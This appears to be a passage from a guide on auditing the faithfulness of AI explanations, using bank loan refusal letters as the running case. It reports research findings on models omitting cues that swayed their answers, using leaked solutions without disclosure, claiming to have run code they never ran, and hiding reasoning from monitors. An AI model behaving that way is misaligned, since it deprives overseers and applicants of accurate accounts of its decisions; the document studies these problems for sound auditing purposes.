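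Even when a model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning may not influence the answer, because the answer may already be settled when the model starts to write. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this post-hoc reasoning and test for it by editing the reasoning. In one test they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer straight away. In another they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. One problem stated that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those people own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent, which shows that its answer depended on the written steps.

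On other tasks, the written steps hardly affected the answer. The last column below gives the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over the cutoff points.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% |
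| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model relied on its reasoning most for algebra questions, which it answered poorly without reasoning. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers without making them more accurate overall. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the extra computing time alone would raise accuracy, and it did not. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, so the model was probably not relying on information hidden in the exact phrasing.

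These edits can show that a model used its reasoning. They can't show that the reasoning mentions everything the model used.

### Adding a cue

To look for omissions, a tester can add an influence on purpose and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added features such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that these shifted the models' answers although the reasoning never mentioned them. The test has four steps:

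1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the stated reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The cues are usually simple. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a Stanford professor's opinion, invented data about the question, including an answer, and code that seems to grade the answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. It takes the 100 posts where readers agreed most clearly that the author was in the wrong and adds a sentence to each saying that an expert disagrees. A bank could add a note to the application: "A colleague in the branch thinks we should refuse this one."

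In an illustrative test, an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions, first without a cue and then with a cue that points to one of the answer options. The model's answer switches to the cued option in 200 cases, and the cue appears in the reasoning for 50 of those, or 25 percent.

Some of these switches may have nothing to do with the cue, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To estimate how many, the auditor asks all the questions again without the cue and counts the answers that change to the option the cue would have suggested. If 40 do, the cue caused only about 160 of the 200 switches. The auditor excludes the rest from the rate, because reasoning is not incomplete when it omits a cue that had no effect. If all 50 mentions fall among those 160, the rate is 50/160, or 31 percent.

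*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, for which a random answer is unlikely to match the cue, and by keeping only questions the model answers correctly without the cue. The cue then suggests a wrong answer, so a switch to that answer is hard to explain except as an effect of the cue.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In the steering vectors paper, any reference to a professor counts, so "The professor suggests C, but I will work it out for myself" would presumably count even if the model then chose C. *CRoS* is stricter and requires the reasoning to acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

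Judges make mistakes too. In one study, the judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 percent of the time. If a judge with that accuracy erred equally often on answers with and without a mention, it would miss 10 of the 50 real mentions in the illustrative test and find 30 that weren't there, raising the measured rate from 25 percent to 35. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two models' published rates therefore means little unless the same judge produced both.

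### What cue tests have found

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length before answering. Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the results for both of Chen and colleagues' models, then the lowest and highest results from Young's.

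| Model | Tested by | Answers that acknowledged the hint, among those it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

Young found that the model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) and those that invited the model to agree with the user (53.9 percent), although he had expected models to be least open about hidden data and marking code. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that where and how a cue appears also matters.

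Young also describes an experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the gap was even wider. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A single acknowledgment rate for a model is therefore not much use to a bank. The auditor should choose cues that resemble what could go wrong in a loan decision, such as a colleague's note or a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity.

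The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the same gap. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers tend to be shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, the applicant's letter comes from the final answer, so an auditor who reads only the thinking text could pass a system whose letters omit the decisive factor.

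Cue tests become less informative as models improve. If a better model falls for the cue on only 20 of the 1,000 questions and mentions it in 5, the rate is still 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 percent, compared with 19 to 31 percent for 50 mentions in 200. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the developer, Anthropic, wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests.)

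### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model spreads its computation across a large network, so any readable account of it must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result in tests of three fairly small models, where at least 80 percent of the answers that switched came with reasoning that did not mention the hint.

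They then ran other tests on the reasoning that had failed. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60 percent in one. They also trained models to forget single steps of the reasoning. For one model, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. So some of the reasoning that left out the hint had still contributed to the answer, or at least reflected something the model relied on.

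The hint can also affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. *Causal mediation analysis* separates this influence from any that bypasses the written reasoning. In a simple version, the model is given the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. If the answer still switches, the reasoning carried the influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the hints' effect came through the reasoning. Someone reading such reasoning would see an argument that affected the answer, but not why the model had argued for that answer.

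Their third piece of evidence is weaker. They sampled the reasoning repeatedly and measured the chance that at least one attempt mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90 percent with 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13 percent of attempts would also reach that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50 percent, and for hints in the form of data or visual marks, extra attempts barely raised it. The first attempt is the one that matters in practice, because an applicant gets only one letter.

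METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". That seems right for a developer looking for signs of trouble, because an incomplete account is still useful if it often contains something relevant. Such an account doesn't help a lender much, because Regulation B requires the letter to name every principal reason. If the colleague's note decided the case and the letter leaves it out, the letter is wrong, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

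### Changing a fact in the application

An auditor doesn't have to add anything artificial. The application already contains facts that might have influenced the decision, and the auditor can change them one at a time:

1. Record the decision and the reasons.
2. Change a fact that the reasons cite, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision moves.
3. Change a fact that the reasons omit, and do the same.

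With a language model, each version of the application needs several runs. If the model refuses 19 of 20 copies of the original and 18 of 20 copies with the missed payments cleared, the difference could easily be chance. If it refuses only 4 of 20 after the change, the missed payments clearly mattered.

An explanation may be true even if changing the fact it cites doesn't change the decision. As in the old loan model, high debt may be enough for a refusal by itself, which would hide the effect of clearing the missed payments. To test whether missed payments count at all, the auditor has to clear them in an application with low debt.

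An explanation is harder to excuse when it omits a fact that changes the answer. Mayne and colleagues give an example from a set of moral dilemmas about a vehicle that can't stop. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. One pair of answers can't rule out chance, but the stated principle sounds neutral, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that sex affected the choice.

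A lender could run the same check with first names or postcodes. If changing only the first name cut refusals from 19 in 20 to 6 in 20, any explanation that mentioned only missed payments and debt would be incomplete.

To test a model's reasons, Atanasova and colleagues inserted single words into texts in 2023, and Matton and colleagues later changed whole concepts. Mayne and colleagues object that random words can be irrelevant to the question or produce unnatural text, and that changing one concept at a time misses facts that act together. They also found that, when applied to cancer patients' records, one existing method for altering concepts produced combinations that made no medical sense. Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the model's probabilities matter as well as its answers. If clearing the missed payments lowers the probability of refusal from 95 to 55 percent, the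 decision stays the same, but the payments had an effect.

Longer explanations also have an unfair advantage here, because a letter that listed every line of the application would pass both the third step and the cue test. The second step partly guards against this, because it would show that most of the cited facts make no difference to the decision.

### Predicting the model from its explanations

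Mayne and colleagues ran forward simulation on a large scale, using other language models instead of people to make the predictions. They reason that someone who has read a faithful account of how a model decides should be better at guessing its answers to similar questions.

The test runs as follows. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question about a slightly different patient. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the related question to the first model and score both predictions. They measure

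normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent, which means the explanations removed 30 percent of the errors. A gain of zero means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictors.

The related questions have to be close to the original, or a wrong prediction may not reflect a poor explanation. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A predictor who understands the explanation may still get this wrong because they don't know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore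 used real records that differed from the original in no more than two features.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, with five predictors. Explanations improved predictions for every model. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. The normalised gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas.

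Part of the shortfall arises because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 percent, while the predictors given its explanations achieved 35.6 percent. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the missing gain.

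Any sensible explanation might improve predictions, even if its writer knew nothing about how the model worked. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
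| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in all five families, and none of these differences appears to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But another model's explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it seems to come from a sensible statement of criteria that many models share. An auditor who runs this test on a bank's system should make the same comparison, because a gain of 30 percent is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge if another model's explanations produce a gain of 28 percent.

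The average also hides some bad failures. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the related question wrong after reading the explanation. Most of these failures did not involve race, sex or age. When the models predicted incomes, failures were more common if the related question changed the person's education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have trouble putting complicated criteria into words, not that they are hiding prejudice. This is mildly reassuring for lenders, although the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues say that an average may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

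In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same design with people as well as language models. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the design to compare models' own reasons with attributions put into words. That comparison would suit a bank choosing between the two kinds of letter.

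### What developers report in system cards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for them includes a score for "unfaithful thinking", based on about 4,100 automated investigations of each model. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

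The name is a little misleading. The score measures whether the thinking text would come as an important surprise to someone who had seen only what the model told the user. It compares two texts the model wrote, so a model would score well if its thinking and final answer both left out the same decisive factor.

Another test in the same card is closer to a cue test and more realistic than most. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software, and checked whether a model that used the solution told the user where it came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 percent of the time. Of the six other Claude models compared, three had higher rates and three had lower ones, but the sample was small and the differences from the lower three were not statistically significant. Anthropic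 calculates the rate both over all the tasks and over only those where the model found the answer. It is unclear from the sentence reporting 70.1 percent which rate is meant, but in either case the model frequently left the most important source out of its account of the work.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5's reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. It also found that the model sometimes reasoned about being graded without saying so. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

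These disclosures are useful, but none gives a buyer a faithfulness rate for a particular use. A bank, for example, can't infer from a programming test how often the same model would leave the real reason out of a refusal letter.

### Evidence from inside the model

All of these tests compare text with behaviour. Researchers with access to a model's weights, which auditors often lack, can also examine its internal activity, the numbers the network calculates between receiving the question and producing the answer.

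The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise something from the model's internal activity. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether probes can tell when a model is solving a problem step by step and when it is writing convincing reasoning for an answer the researchers supplied. The probes have no access to the instructions. According to the paper's subtitle, detecting unfaithful reasoning with metrics "fails where models are wrong", which is where a lender would most need it. Probes in general can show that information is present in the network, but not that the model used it.

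To find out what the model used, researchers change its internal activity and see whether its answer changes. Suppose the model refuses an application with missed payments but approves the same application without them. The researchers run both and record the internal activity. They then rerun the approved application, but at one place in the network they replace the activity with what they recorded there during the refusal. If the model now refuses, that place carries information the decision depends on. By trying many places, they can learn how the missed payments affect the answer and compare this with the reasons the model gives.

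In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the combination gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

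That explanation would pass every test described so far. It cites the right numbers, and changing either of them changes the answer. Someone who used the schoolbook method to predict the model's other sums would be right whenever the model was. Only the internal evidence shows that the explanation misdescribes the process. This may not matter for a refusal letter, because the law requires the letter to state which factors counted, not how the network combined them. It would matter to a developer trying to work out why the model sometimes adds incorrectly.

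Reading a network's activity is difficult, and the readings can be wrong. The September system card describes a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns the activity at one point in a text into a description in words. In one case, the model had rewritten a game's computer opponent and reported that the second version won decisively in its runs, although it had run nothing. The autoencoder's description was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". Here Anthropic could confirm the reading independently, because the model had no means of running code in that conversation.

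Most readings have no such confirmation. In another group of cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, but the readings suggested that it had already decided. That would be the post-hoc reasoning Lanham and colleagues looked for, but the readings are also explanations written by a language model, and they could be plausible but false. Researchers could test a reading by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the decision changes too. The cases also came mostly from an early version of the model and from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how often such mismatches occur.

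Benchmarks for these methods are at an early stage. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), covers four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find the components that produce a particular behaviour. The other tests whether it can find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the digit to carry in a sum. In the second part, methods that researchers had trained with examples of the target quantity did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into interpretable pieces, did no better than the network's ordinary neurons. BlackboxNLP, a workshop later in 2025, used MIB for an open competition. Entrants improved on the original results in both parts, though only one team entered the second.

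The better methods depend on knowing what to look for, which is a problem for an auditor who suspects an unmentioned reason but doesn't know what it is. Neither part of the benchmark scores written explanations. A method that does well on MIB is more credible, but the auditor would still have to show that it works on the bank's model and on decisions like the bank's.

### When a model needs no written reasoning

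The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As this ability improves, a model's written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues' model needed its written steps for algebra, which is why editing them changed so many answers. A model that can do the algebra without writing out steps may still write the same ones and not depend on them.

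*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Both checks are worth running, but the paper distinguishes them from faithfulness. A model would pass both if it found the answer some other way and then wrote a complete, readable solution.

Without writing out their reasoning, language models can now solve problems much harder than deciding a loan from a few facts. The bank should therefore assume that its model could reach a decision without the reasoning it displays, and an auditor should give more weight to tests that work whether or not the model uses that reasoning. Two such tests are changing the facts in an application and predicting decisions on related applications, because both compare the explanation with what the model decides. Cutting or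 editing the reasoning is still useful, but if the decision stays the same, the auditor learns only that the model didn't need the text, and the reasons in it could be right or wrong.

The bank could also have a program make the decision instead of the language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. The program's steps show how the answer was reached, but not how the model translated the question. The bank could have a language model read the applicant's documents and record whether there are missed payments, high debt or a short credit history, then decide using a simple rule like the one in the loan table. An auditor could check the letters against the rule exactly, and check the three recorded facts against the documents. This would not work for tasks that nobody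 can reduce to a program, but it would work for deciding a loan from three facts.

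## Reaching and reporting a finding

An auditor who can read the lending rule can check every letter against it. But banks often keep their models confidential, so what an auditor can conclude depends on what the bank lets them see.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, and *white-box* access gives full access to the model, including its weights. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, the documentation and details of how the company uses the system. The table shows what an auditor of the refusal letters could do with each kind of information.

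| The auditor can see | What they can check | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Whether clearing the named features leads to an approval | Features that raise the risk without changing the decision |
| Decisions and risk scores | Attributions, and any ranking of reasons by points | An input that matters only for rare applicants |
| The model's weights | Which inputs the model reads, and sometimes the exact calculation | Whether this is the model that made the decisions |
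| Training data and decision logs | Which model version refused each applicant, and whether staff stepped in | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

Even with the small loan model, an auditor who saw only approvals and refusals would conclude that the model ignored credit history. An auditor who saw the scores would find that the model used it, which matters if a regulator ranks reasons by points.

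Queries are also a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a lender's model uses the postcode for only 1 applicant in 10,000. An auditor who changed the postcode on 300 random applications would have about a 3 percent chance of including such an applicant. With the model file, the auditor would see immediately that the postcode was an input.

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and they warn that explanations produced from queries alone are often misleading. This warning is mainly about how companies produce explanations. It matters less to an auditor who already has a letter and a precise claim about it, because the auditor can test the claim directly by resubmitting the amended application.

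*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that the results of such access are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the system the bank actually uses. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests can change a model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor can guard against this by resubmitting past applications and comparing the scores with those in the bank's log.

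Banks can give auditors more access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The auditor can run tests remotely on the company's servers, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model. The auditor can also work on site in a secure room, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Or the company can rely on confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, as it would with financial auditors. The report has to state what access the auditor had, because a finding of no false letters is weaker evidence if the auditor saw only decisions.

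### Who chooses the explainer, the reference and the sample

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations in which the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing from those in which their interests conflict. Two engineers looking for a bug want the same thing, but a bank that has refused an applicant has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant might use it to contest the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank will have many explanations to choose from, since post hoc methods can explain the same decision in different ways. Companies can also shape post hoc explanations so that harmful decisions look harmless.

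In both the loan model and Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, switching between defensible references was enough to change the leading reason. A bank that chose the reference on its own could therefore pick whichever reason was easier to defend, without falsifying any calculations.

Choosing the sample gives the bank even more control. Suppose 4 percent of the bank's refusal letters are false, and all the false ones went to people with short credit histories. If the bank supplies 300 letters sent to people with long histories, the auditor will find no false ones. If the auditor instead draws 300 at random from the full list of refusals, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 200,000.

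The bank should still have a say, because it knows the model and bears the consequences of the claim. It could propose the explainer and the reference input, with reasons, while the auditor adds a second reference input and draws the sample. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, judges independence by who controls which systems an assessment covers, which questions it can address and whether its findings are published. By that standard, an outside firm that tests only the letters the bank selects isn't very independent.

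Internal auditors usually have better access, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible and rarely see the results. External audits, however, may come after the system is in use, when the harm has already started. A bank could reasonably have its own staff test the letters before launch and an outside auditor repeat part of the work afterwards.

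Bordt and colleagues argue that a test can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly. They are right about discrimination. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank treats women unfairly should compare its decisions for similar men and women rather than study the letters explaining them. But the law also requires those letters to be accurate, which depends largely on whether they are consistent with the model.

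### Proof that the bank ran the explainer it declared

Some of the bank's freedom to choose can be removed with cryptography. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system that lets an applicant confirm how a bank calculated an explanation without seeing the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. The bank publishes a *commitment* to its model, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the weights but would not match any other set of weights. It can commit to the explainer's settings in the same way.
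2. The applicant submits an application along with a random number. The system combines this with a secret random number that the bank committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate the altered applications that the explainer needs. Neither side can steer the choice.
3. The bank returns the decision, an explanation from a version of LIME, and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.
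4. The applicant's software checks the proof. If it passes, the bank used the committed model and settings and ran the declared explainer correctly.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets, two of them about credit, using small neural networks and random forests. They also tried a variant called BorderLIME, which first looks for a similar input that gets the opposite decision and then builds the explanation around that input. This could suit refusal letters, because if every application near the applicant's is also refused, ordinary LIME has no approvals to compare them with. The table gives the averages for the neural networks.

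| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the bank to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time for the applicant to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The proofs are slow to produce, though checking them is almost instant. At these speeds, a 64-processor server handling one letter at a time would need about eight days to process a bank's 10,000 letters with LIME, and more than a month with BorderLIME. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so a larger model would presumably take longer.

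Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof cannot reveal a model that its owner has corrupted, and that explanations also need to be faithful, stable and robust to attack. On the loan model, a LIME-style calculation gives all three features the same value. The proof would confirm that the bank had calculated these values correctly, but the bank could still break the tie to support a false letter.

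The proof would still help an auditor, who could rely on the bank having used one model and one explainer for everyone. The auditor would then have to test whether that explainer gives the right reasons.

### What 300 letters can show

Suppose the auditor draws 300 refusal letters at random and finds none that are unfaithful. If the true share of unfaithful letters is p, the probability of this result is

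(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1 percent, this comes to 0.049. A failure rate of 1 percent or more would have produced at least one failure about 95 percent of the time, so the result supports a failure rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. When a sample has no failures, 3 divided by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

Each failure the auditor finds raises the limit.

| Unfaithful letters found in 300 | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
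|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A rate below 1 percent may still affect a lot of people. If the bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year, almost 200 of them could receive a false letter.

Requiring a perfect sample can also fail a good bank. A bank with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, would get through 300 letters without a failure only 74 percent of the time. If the auditor instead drew 473 letters and allowed one failure, the bank would pass 92 percent of the time, and a pass would support the same 1 percent limit. The auditor has to choose between these plans before looking at any letters, because drawing more letters after a failure and then applying the easier rule would lower the confidence below 95 percent.

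The conclusion applies only to the population the sample came from. If 2 percent of refused applicants are recent immigrants, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no failures in six letters is consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 percent in that group. An auditor worried about a small group has to draw a separate sample from it.

The result also applies only to the model version that made those decisions and to the test the auditor used. If the test misses one false letter in five, finding no failures in 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on the failure rate, instead of 1 percent. This is another reason to run the reliability controls first, including planting some letters the auditor knows to be false.

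NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, makes similar points about AI testing in general. Many findings will be probabilistic, samples must support generalisation, and results normally apply to the time of the test because systems and their surroundings change.

### Where the pass mark comes from

The 1 percent limit in this example does not come from any law or standard. Few frameworks set a pass mark for explanations, and AI Verify explicitly does not. NIST planned its draft as a general framework because AI testing is developing too quickly to prescribe methods, and it warns that some requirements can't be turned into testable criteria.

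Infidelity scores also aren't comparable between models, which is a technical obstacle for a regulator that wants to set a single maximum for all lenders. A score of 229 was mediocre for the loan model, where the best possible was 143, but it could be excellent or terrible for another model.

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a company can't adjust it after seeing its results. A fixed threshold also lets a regulator compare lenders. Bogen notes that assessments against defined standards are good at triggering action, such as compulsory fixes, but she warns against pursuing this kind of precision at the expense of broader inquiry. A limit on the share of false letters avoids the problem with infidelity because it counts letters instead of units of a metric, though it would still need a common definition of a false letter.

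Another option is to compare the model with a simpler one. Suppose a readable scorecard catches 780 out of every 1,000 defaults, and a complex model that refuses the same number of people catches 800. If 1 percent of the complex model's 20,000 yearly refusal letters are false and none of the scorecard's are, the bank sends 200 false letters to catch 20 more of every 1,000 defaults. It should have to explain why that is worthwhile. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that anyone unwilling to leave a company any discretion should forbid black-box models and favour readable ones. But a comparison can't show that either model is good enough, and sometimes the simpler model will be much less accurate.

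Judging case by case lets evaluators account for differences in the stakes, since a false reason for a film recommendation does little harm. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) describes lenders validating that a particular explanation technique is reliable in the context where they use it. But a company may judge its own case generously once it knows the score. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range of results before they run the test, which guards against this.

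For refusal letters, it is probably best to choose a maximum failure rate for the particular product, write down the reason for that rate before testing, and compare the result with a readable model's.

### Fitting the evidence into an assurance argument

A test result supports one claim, but the people who rely on an audit usually want to know something broader. An *assurance argument* connects the two by breaking the general claim into smaller ones and giving the evidence for each, so a reader can see which part would fail if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

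Under the University of York's guidance, the refusal letters count as explanations given to justify a decision. The university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks only that operators can provide such explanations, not that the explanations are accurate, so the argument also needs a claim that they are accurate.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank can justify its automated refusals to applicants | The four claims below | The failure of any of them |
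| The letters match the model | Resubmitted applications for 300 random letters | Too many false letters |
| The test can recognise a false letter | Letters the auditor planted, and a model with known reasons | The test passes a planted letter |
| The auditor tested the model that made the decisions | Past applications, rescored and compared with the log | Scores that don't match |
| Applicants understand the letters | A controlled test with readers | Too many readers who misjudge what would get them the loan |

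This layout makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. A chart of Shapley values from AI Verify would not belong in any row, because it doesn't show that the letters match the model or that anyone understands them.

Aviation regulators are developing requirements that vary the evidence needed with the AI system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they cover explainability, among other elements. EASA would classify AI systems by how much authority they have and adjust its assurance requirements to how much they affect safety. Under the same approach, a bank would need stronger evidence for a model that rejects loan applicants by itself than for one that advises a loan officer.

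These requirements are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a new version of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which extends the agency's work to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

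That extension changes who an explanation is for. A pilot can use an explanation to decide whether to follow a system's advice. If nobody is on board, the readers will mostly be engineers and accident investigators, who have more time and want more detail, so an assurance argument written for the pilot would need new evidence. A bank would also need new evidence if its staff stopped reviewing its model's refusals.

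### What US bank regulators' guidance covers

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a model that predicts loan defaults from past records.

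The guidance barely covers explanations. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, noting that they may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory when a bank checks whether the model's design is sound. It offers comparison with other models as an alternative. It doesn't discuss refusal letters or how to test whether an explanation is faithful, and it defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. A false refusal letter fits that definition only indirectly, for instance if it leads to a lawsuit.

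Other parts of the guidance are more useful to an auditor. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who are independent enough to be critical and have the standing to get things changed. It also applies its principles to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor withholds the code.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that its guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

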